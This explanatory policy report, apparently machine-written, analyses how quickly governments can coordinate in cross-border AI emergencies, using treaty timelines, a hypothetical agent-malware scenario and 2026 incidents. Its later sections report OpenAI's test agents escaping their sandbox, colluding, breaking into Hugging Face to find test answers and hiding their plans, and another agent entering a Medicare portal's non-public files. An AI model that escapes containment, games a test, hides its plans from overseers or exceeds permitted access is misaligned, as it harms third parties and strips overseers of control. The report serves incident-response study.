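# How fast governments can act together in a cross-border AI emergency

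## Why states cannot negotiate a response while an AI incident is under way

An AI incident is any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Most are small and local, such as a chatbot giving someone bad medical advice or a coding assistant deleting a firm's database. An incident becomes a cross-border AI emergency when it threatens severe harm in more than one country and no country can contain it alone. These emergencies spread through networks that already cross borders, such as cloud services, payment systems and software updates. The damage can occur in one country while the company able to stop it is in another's jurisdiction.

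*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) offers eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an incident, which means passing it from a company or national authority to the international level. One criterion is whether containment requires international coordination, which is close to the definition above. Another is whether AI was a cause, and how confident assessors are of this. Assessors then escalate the incident, issue an alert so that other states get information or offer help, or discard it. Three kinds of event go straight to escalation even if nobody has yet shown any harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the exfiltration (copying out) of a model's weights, which are the numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model; and a developer's loss of control over its own system.

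States can negotiate a response to an emergency while it is under way, or they can use a pre-arranged framework of rules, contacts, powers and resources. Governments handle most new problems the first way, and it usually takes them months or years.

### From the event to joint action

Six steps lie between the start of an event and a joint response. Somebody detects the trouble, somebody finds its cause, those who know notify the governments that don't, the governments agree on the facts, someone obtains a mandate to act, and someone carries the action out. Three delays cover the whole stretch:

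- The notification delay runs from the start of the event to the moment somebody tells the affected governments.
- The decision delay runs from that moment to a joint or authorised decision.
- The action delay runs from the decision to its first practical effect.

When a response first has a practical effect, recovery is still a long way off. *Designing escalation criteria* separates containing an incident from regaining control of the system, repairing the technical damage and repairing the damage to society, and the later stages can take far longer than the response itself.

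Companies detect most AI incidents, either because they are the victims or because their model is in use. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, write that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. They add that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to examine proprietary models themselves or to compel disclosure. So a ministry will often learn of an AI incident when a company chooses to report it, or when services such as hospitals go offline.

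The cause of an AI incident is harder to find than that of an ordinary computer failure, because the first signs look the same. Investigators have to establish whether an AI system is driving the event, which model it is, whose account it runs on, and whether a person or a state is directing it. The right response depends on the answers. A provider can close the account of a criminal who is renting a commercial model, but no provider can switch off a model if someone has copied the weights and runs them on private machines. The evidence may be in the provider's logs, the victim's network records and a cloud company's billing data, quite possibly in three countries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists detection, attribution and coordination with law enforcement among the areas where organisations hit by AI-enabled attacks may still need guidance.

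Notification comes next, and every hand-off gives someone a reason to wait. A company's lawyers worry about liability, and its managers about customers. Its security staff don't want to publish a weakness before they have fixed it. The home government may prefer to understand the matter before it tells foreigners. The EU has tried to set a deadline for the first hand-off. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models as requiring providers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The Code also establishes that a report is no admission of wrongdoing, which removes one of the lawyers' reasons for staying silent. Two days is quick for regulation, but software can go round the world several times in that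 period. The deadline also covers only the company's report to the authorities, and telling other governments comes after that.

Governments that receive the same warning still have to agree on what it means, and most of them must rely on the account of the country that hosts the company, because that country has the evidence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's warning to policymakers that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel was referring to policy made over years, but the same problem arises when governments have a single night to respond. A government that waits for proof acts late, but acting sooner could mean shutting down a service that half its economy uses because of a wrong guess.

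Most of the time goes into getting a mandate, because diplomats can rarely commit their governments on their own. A delegate sends a draft to the capital and waits for instructions while the foreign, interior, defence and digital ministries give their views. With time zones and weekends, one such round can easily take a day, and every change to the text starts another. In a body that decides by consensus, any one delegation can hold up all the others, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that negotiators also weaken the text until nobody objects. A treaty must then be ratified. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on why AI treaty-making stalls, lists what ratification can involve: a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries, a check against existing law, and new domestic rules.

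Rivalry between states makes the mandate even harder to agree on. To ask for help, a government has to reveal which of its systems have failed, and perhaps how. If one of its own companies built the model, it would also be admitting fault in front of competitors. Any limit that states accept in an emergency may stay in place afterwards, so each state considers how the wording would affect it over the next ten years. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also judge that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home.

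Once governments have decided what to do, companies have to carry it out. The measures that would stop a misused model are technical, and *AI Security Priorities* assigns them to the provider: isolating the servers on which the model answers requests, revoking customers' access, returning to an earlier version known to be safe, and restricting what its agents may do. A minister cannot take any of these steps, so the length of the action delay depends on whether a government can give the company an order that the company accepts as lawful, and on whether the company's staff have practised carrying one out.

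### Five features that shorten the delays

A pre-arranged framework can have up to five features, and each attacks a particular part of the delay.

- A trigger is the agreed condition that starts a duty to notify or puts the framework into operation.
- Contact points are named offices, reachable at any hour, that send and receive alerts for a government or an organisation.
- Standing authority is power that states grant in advance to an official or a body, who can then act in an emergency without a new decision by those states.
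- Prepared resources are money, staff, equipment, software or legal texts that stand ready beforehand.
- Exercises are rehearsals of the whole sequence with the people who would have to do it.

A trigger and contact points mainly shorten the notification delay, and standing authority shortens the decision delay. Resources and exercises mainly shorten the action delay, though exercises also tend to reveal contact points that don't answer.

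Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws a similar list from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure: advance commitments to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and standing venues for meeting. He argues that AI companies' own safety policies have good triggers, but that these work inside a single firm. In a crisis involving several firms and governments, "critical conversations will either be held for the first time" or go ahead without anyone knowing how the others reason. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies comparable tests to individual countries, including whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, and whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. A country could pass all of these tests without having anyone to contact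 abroad.

### Chatham House's account of the barriers

Wilkinson and colleagues (March 2026) identify four barriers to international AI governance. The first is geopolitical deadlock. The United States and China both treat AI as a contest for national advantage, and most other countries care more about access to the technology than about rules for it. The second is weak institutions. No international body has the enforcement power or technical capacity to constrain states and companies, and Wilkinson and colleagues think none yet looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis. The third is the imbalance between public and private resources. The British government committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and according to the paper, major AI companies spend more than that in a week. The fourth is what the paper calls knowledge collapse. Declining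 trust in media, government and science leaves states without a shared way to settle disputes about evidence.

This is a persuasive explanation of why AI treaties stall, but some parts of it apply to a single emergency more than others. The resource gap directly affects detection and finding the cause, since a government that cannot examine a model has to rely on what the company tells it. The loss of trust affects whether governments can agree on the facts. Shared values probably matter less during an emergency than at a summit, because two governments that disagree about nearly everything can both want their ports working again, and they can pass on an account number without approving of each other.

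### How long ordinary AI rule-making takes

Three recent efforts give a sense of the normal pace. The EU had the easiest task, because its members already share a parliament and a court. Its officials first proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024, about three years after the proposal, and it applies in stages. In 2026, the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by another 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

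The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has taken longer and achieved less. Sud.ua, a Ukrainian legal news site, dates the start of talks on the organisation's AI convention to 2022 in *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024) and opened it for signature that September. Five signatories must ratify the convention, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. LexBlog explains that it then enters into force on the first of the month after a three-month wait. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and still only that one ratification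 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Because the EU is not itself a member of the Council of Europe, none of the three required ratifications by members had been made. If four more signatories, including three members, had ratified on 15 November 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 March 2027, almost three years after its adoption.

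The United Nations moved faster, but on a much less demanding agreement. In September 2024, its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They then had to negotiate what the two would do. According to the official calendar, United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations opened on 17 January 2025. A first draft came out on 19 March and went through five readings by 12 May. Delegates read a 15 May revision three times in two weeks, and further revisions followed on 4 June, 24 June and 17 July. The General Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025, eleven months after the decision in principle. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), and the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July.

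The drafts also show that a restriction to non-military AI was part of what the delegates were bargaining over. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the word "non-military" appears only in a description of the earlier compact. The third revision, three weeks later, applied the restriction to the resolution itself, and the fourth extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. That wording stayed in the final text. It took seven months of consultation to set up a body that writes reports, and part of that time was spent excluding military matters from them.

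None of this gives the United Nations much to use in an emergency. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 experts produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs. They could in principle write a brief about an emergency in progress, but they have no power to investigate a company, issue an alert or instruct anyone, and the resolution gives them no emergency task. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the panel's co-chairs went further and declined to make any policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its next session is on 3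 and 4 May 2027, so if an emergency had begun the day after the first session closed, states would have had to wait nearly ten months to discuss it at the second. The General Assembly has so far mandated no sessions after that one.

The Council of Europe's convention cannot help either until it enters into force. Even then, its parties would meet in a conference that, according to Portfolio, is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. The convention's rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Under the text on lagen.nu, each state declares for itself how it will address the risks from other companies.

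Of the three, only the AI Act gives a public body power over AI companies. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This could matter a good deal in an emergency, but the power covers only the EU market, so a company can withdraw a model there and keep running it for customers everywhere else.

### Five countries in 24 hours

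Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long chains of actions on computers with little supervision, gains access to a stolen customer account at a large AI company. At hour 0 it plants malware in a shipping firm's network. Whenever a defence blocks the malware, the agent rewrites it and tries again. The malware reaches a second country at hour 5, a third at hour 10, a fourth at hour 17 and a fifth at hour 24. The AI company has its headquarters in the second country. Closing the account would stop the agent from spreading and rewriting the malware, but local technicians would still have to clean the infected machines.

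The table shows the six steps alongside that spread. All the numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real incident. They show only how the delays add up. In the framework column, notification begins as soon as someone detects the problem and runs alongside the search for the cause, because the agreed trigger is reasonable suspicion.

| Step | No framework: hours taken | Finished at hour | Countries reached | With framework: hours taken | Finished at hour | Countries reached |
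|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Finding the cause | 12 | 18 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 3 |
| Notification | 8 | 26 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Agreement on the facts | 24 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Mandate | 72 | 122 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Execution | 12 | 134 | 5 | 4 | 23 | 4 |

Without a framework, the notification delay is 26 hours, the decision delay 96 hours and the action delay 12 hours. A framework cuts these delays to 7, 12 and 4 hours. The response arrives 111 hours earlier, and about three quarters of the saving comes from the shorter decision delay. The 72 hours allowed for a mandate are, if anything, optimistic, because diplomats would have to agree in three days on coercive measures against a company in one of their countries.

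With prior agreement, states don't have to search for the right office, argue over whether this counts as an emergency, draft a mandate or wait for ratification. Finding the cause also takes a little less time if the company has already agreed to open its logs. Detection is no faster. Noticing the trouble and understanding it take 16 of the 23 hours in the framework column, and a treaty can't make a security team read logs faster. If detection takes two hours longer, the account closes at hour 25, too late to keep the software from reaching the fifth country. Even with that delay, the damage ends more than four days sooner than it would without prior agreement.

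States could recover some of those 16 hours by letting the standing authority act on suspicion. If the company had to suspend a suspect account before anyone had confirmed the cause, with an hour to decide and four to carry it out, the spread would stop at hour 12, after reaching three countries. Acting on suspicion would also produce false alarms. Some suspended accounts would belong to a hospital or a power company, and an attacker who learned to fake the alert could use it to switch off other people's services. Mengesha argues that, for triggers in general, false positives erode credibility and build pressure to relax the standard, while false negatives let harm accumulate undetected.

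The framework helps much less if the agent runs on copied weights and has no account to close. Whoever hosts the machines must then carry out the response, and that could be dozens of firms in countries that never joined the framework. The government of the second country may also refuse to act, even though standing authority lets it do so without asking anyone's permission. Its own ministries may depend on the model, or it may suspect that the country raising the alarm wants to hurt a competitor.

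### Clashing interests or missing procedure

On a rival view, the delay comes entirely from states wanting different things, and contact points and standing authority will go unused as long as their interests are opposed. Wilkinson and colleagues state this view most clearly. They argue that AI governance has failed because the political economy of AI makes coordination close to impossible, and that better-designed summits or clearer principles will not fix that. They still see a use for procedure. Their case studies lead them to think that governance after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions, and they want states to prepare for that moment. On their account, opposed interests block agreement in calm times, a crisis makes agreement easier for a while, and what anyone can achieve in that period depends on earlier preparation.

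The record of ordinary rule-making supports both sides. The EU strongly supported the Council of Europe's convention. It signed on the first day and the European Parliament backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, yet the process still took 20 months, which suggests that procedure caused the delay. But Andorra and San Marino signed on the same day and have not ratified the convention, though presumably neither has an AI industry to shield or a very long legislative queue. Indifference may explain their delay better than either theory. Portfolio offers a more political reason for governments to be cautious: once the convention enters into force, its conference of parties will start to interpret it, and over time could build up expectations that the signatories did not agree to.

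At the United Nations, conflicting interests seem to delay agreement more than procedure does. The fight over the military exclusion was about scope, and better drafting rules would not have ended it. Tanner and colleagues note that in the written submissions before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Center on International Cooperation reports that more than a year after the General Assembly settled the terms of reference, states still differ over the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance. The nuclear safety conventions also support this explanation. Cold War tensions had blocked such agreements before the Chernobyl disaster, but states concluded them soon after it, using diplomatic procedures that had hardly changed.

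Mengesha raises a problem that neither side fully addresses, drawing on experiments modelled on climate negotiations. Players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe, which strikes if the total falls below a threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among players who would all prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. Governments may not behave like players in a laboratory game, but if they do, states with fully compatible interests could still fail to act together because none can see what the others will do. A published commitment would help in that case, so the remedy would be procedural even though the failure looks from outside like a clash of interests.

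Governments may respond slowly because they lack an agreed procedure or because their interests conflict. Both explanations predict that allies with a framework will be fast and rivals without one will be slow, so the useful comparison is between allies who have no framework and rivals who do. The rivals should be faster if procedure matters more, and the allies should be faster if interests do. Even this comparison can mislead, because states tend to build frameworks where their interests already agree, and they might have acted just as fast without one. The best test is a framework that states set up when relations were friendlier and that one of them later had a strong reason to ignore. If that government still reports an incident promptly when the report embarrasses it, that is good evidence that the procedure itself has some effect.

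Timing each step within a single incident would also help separate procedural delay from political delay. Hours that officials spend finding the right counterpart, waiting for instructions or looking for a legal basis are procedural. When every government accepts the facts and one keeps returning the draft with the same objection, the delay comes from that government's interests. Exercises offer a baseline because no government loses a market or reveals a real weakness in a rehearsal. The time that the same officials need for the same scenario in an exercise is close to a pure measure of procedural delay. Much of the extra time in a real emergency is due to politics, along with some ordinary confusion. Governments would have to record and publish timings for both exercises and emergencies, and those embarrassed by the results have little reason to do so.

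## How governments responded to two AI incidents in 2026

Public records of two AI incidents are detailed enough to show how long parts of the government response took. In the first, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people in huge numbers in December 2025 and January 2026. In the second, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into outside computer systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government website. Neither was a cross-border AI emergency in the full sense, because neither shut down an essential service. The delays came at different stages. Governments noticed the Grok images almost at once and then acted one by one, while most of the delay over OpenAI's agents came before any government knew about the break-ins.

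### Grok and the separate national responses

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and runs on the social network X. In December 2025 it began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them minors. Users had found they could upload a photograph of a real person and have Grok "undress" them. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists the measures governments took and reports that major jurisdictions responded within days, but it doesn't date each measure. The right-hand column of the table is a judgement based on the kind of measure, not a finding of the article.

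| Authority | Measure | Direct effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Banned Grok | Ended lawful access inside the two countries |
| United Kingdom | Accelerated enforcement of the Online Safety Act; Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation | None until the investigation led to an order |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices | None, but secured evidence |
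| India | Demanded compliance reports | None |
| Brazil | The chief prosecutor called on X to stop within five days or face legal action | Depended on X |
| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok | None, but secured evidence |
| California | The attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | Depended on xAI |
| US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores | Depended on Apple and Google |

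The notification delay was close to zero because officials could see the images themselves and needed no warning from xAI or another government. National governments also decided quickly. They never made a joint decision, so the joint decision delay cannot be measured.

xAI responded in the same piecemeal way. It stopped Grok from creating sexualised deepfakes in the jurisdictions where they are illegal, and users elsewhere could carry on.

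xAI dealt with each authority separately, and countries that took longer to find a legal basis for acting left their residents exposed for longer. The countries that already banned such images could have sent xAI a joint demand with a single deadline, such as Brazil's five days. The slower countries would then have been protected as quickly as the fastest, and small states without a regulator of Ofcom's size would probably have gained the most.

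Regulators could also have shared the work of collecting evidence. The Commission's preservation order, the Paris raid and India's demand for reports all sought information about the same product feature. Regulators would have needed a legal channel to share the results. The closest one Just Security identifies is the 24-hour network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which is open only to parties to the treaty and only for certain kinds of police cooperation.

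Just Security attributes the failure to missing infrastructure, not to a lack of political will. This is only partly convincing, because after xAI's changes the tool remained available where no law prohibited the images, and faster alerts between regulators would not make those images illegal. The article partly acknowledges this limit, since its proposed duty to respond would extend only as far as each state's "domestic capabilities". Its argument is much stronger for the images of minors, which it notes are not protected expression anywhere. Governments agreed that those images were wrong, had the facts and had laws they could use, but each authority still wrote its own letter.

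The company was within the territory of the United States, so a binding federal order there might have changed Grok for every user in the world, if American law had allowed one. Free-speech protections make content rules hard to write in the United States. The American measures on Just Security's list are a letter from one state's attorney general and a request from senators.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

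In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models, running as agents, got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the incident and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, the investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

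The dates in the next table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the date of the Commission's statement, which comes from Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity; staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
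| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI takes the affected internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A further alert at OpenAI |
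| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR publishes the outside investigation |

Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's message to Hugging Face. For the first eight, OpenAI did not know that its agents had carried out the attack, and after the alert of 19 July it took about a day to make the connection. The delay was therefore almost entirely a failure of detection. In an earlier message, on 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, apparently in good faith, whether it had been harmed.

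OpenAI could have known sooner. The staff on call investigated the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and advised that the test did not need to stop. After the more serious alert of 5 July, OpenAI spent two days adding restrictions and then resumed testing. A day later, agents were on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company seems to have lacked an internal trigger that would stop the test regardless of what the person on call thought of the alert.

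Governments became involved late and had little to do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI had notified the Commission by 23 July, at most twelve days after the break-in began and at most three days after OpenAI traced it. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for ten days. A Commission spokesman described the cooperation with OpenAI as good. OpenAI's account of its response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood and the affected companies, but no government.

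To form their own view of the facts, officials had to rely largely on what OpenAI released. The fullest public account appeared 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack, and OpenAI set its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and everything that happened once OpenAI knew. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the investigators had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. They used AI models to help read the records, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found that this analysis tended to treat the rogue agents' own reasoning as true.

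The Commission apparently wanted more information than the companies had volunteered. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI for details of its security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and asked the same of Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Commission has so far established no breach of EU law.

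### The Medicare portal

The other break-in happened earlier and stayed hidden longer. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The Australian government later released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events almost hour by hour.

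| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI records it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI, or the agency that runs the portal |
| Record until OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email until somebody reads it | 10 September, 2.42am, to 11 September, 2.12pm | 35½ hours | The agency, or OpenAI by using a better address |
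| Reading until the portal goes offline | 11 September to 15 September, 6pm | 4 days | The agency |
| Portal offline until the prime minister's office knows | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The agency and its minister's office |
| Prime minister's office until the public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The government |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took 84 days to say anything, and several outlets repeated the figure, including Tom's Hardware in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count starts on 18 June, the date in California when the breach occurred. According to the documents, it was already the early hours of 19 June in Australia, so the delay was 83 days by Australian dates. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* says OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, and the time difference may also explain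 that one-day discrepancy.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what its documents call "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the 54 days might have been much longer. Australian government systems had not detected the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's promise that investigators would examine why.

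OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a company spokesperson attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the same reason at an Australian parliamentary inquiry and admitted that it was a poor one. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and had learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. That lesson supports a trigger based on reasonable suspicion rather than the something closer to proof that OpenAI had waited for.

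### Delay inside the Australian government

OpenAI eventually sent the warning to an inbox that Services Australia, which administers Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The agency also has a security operations centre that works around the clock. Staff there could have dealt with the message at 2.42am, but there was no arrangement for getting it to them.

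The email lay unread for longer than the malware in the five-country example needed to reach all five countries.

Like OpenAI, Services Australia checked the facts before telling anyone else. Its security team read the email on a Friday afternoon and began validating the weakness on Monday. It confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5.26 that afternoon. The portal went offline 34 minutes later. No foreign government or minister had to approve the shutdown, and the action delay after executives agreed to it was a few hours at most.

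News of the breach took longer to reach ministers' offices. The agency briefed the minister's advisers on Thursday, at a regular meeting. On Friday, one of the minister's staff saw in the press that OpenAI had published six other incidents and asked whether it would publish this one next. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied by text that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing unless both sides consented. On Saturday, nine days after the email, the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about the breach. Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard that day, after a member of the minister's staff suggested involving it, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

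The agency had marked the incident as low in impact, which was reasonable on the evidence it had, so it would be unfair to put all of this down to incompetence. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. People would presumably have worked through the weekend if they had believed that patient records were leaking. The nine days therefore show how a government handles a puzzling report that seems minor, and may not show much about what it could do in a crisis. But the early signs of a serious AI incident can look just as minor, as the staff on call at OpenAI found in June.

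Of the 92 days between the breach and the message to the prime minister's office, 83 came before OpenAI's email. OpenAI had known about the breach for 29 days when it sent the email, and the government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. Services Australia has often been slower than OpenAI to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the national privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of them, the agency sent the report 50 days or more after becoming aware of the breach.

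The delay may have affected other governments as well. On 21 September, Australia and 21 other countries signed a joint statement calling for global oversight of AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* reports. Albanese's office had known about the breach for two days by then, but he didn't announce it until 24 September, Australian time. The other countries may well have signed without knowing that an AI agent had just been inside an Australian government system.

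### What the reporting laws required

Several laws now tell AI developers to report serious incidents, and none of them clearly covered these two break-ins.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used in training |
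| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| In force during the break-ins | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
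| Covered the Hugging Face attack | Disputed | No, according to the state |

The dispute over EU law is about whether the AI Act covers incidents that arise from testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore consider it inapplicable to the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official, however, said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) agree with the Commission about this attack but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

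OpenAI notified the Commission within the Code's five-day limit if the limit runs from 20 July, when the company traced the attack to its agents. If it runs from the attack itself, it expired on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. A deadline that starts with the incident would be impossible to meet in cases like this, but one that starts with discovery gives companies no reason to look harder for incidents.

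Two other cases show how much the phrase "serious incident" leaves open to interpretation. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of OpenAI's agents left each other messages on a German wiki for software developers. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI on this but would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. In the second case, known as the RubyGems incident, the AI Office was in touch with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to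 report applies.

California's reporting threshold is clearer but harder to meet. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that results in death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold. Whether the deception criterion applied is debatable, since the agents tried to keep their plans secret. Under the proposed international escalation criteria, a loss of control would count even without an injury.

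OpenAI now wants California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposed wording would fit the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach.

New York's RAISE Act could not have helped in either case because, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Australia had no law requiring AI incidents to be reported. Its government is considering one that would cover AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a law.

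Such deadlines would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection and the public the day after. They would have mattered a lot in the Medicare case. If the Code's five days had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email. California's 15 days would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. OpenAI may have moved faster with Hugging Face because the company had already announced its break-in and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could expect exposure if it stayed silent, whereas nobody else knew about the Medicare incident. A more charitable explanation is that by August OpenAI was working through a long queue of incidents, since it has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide.

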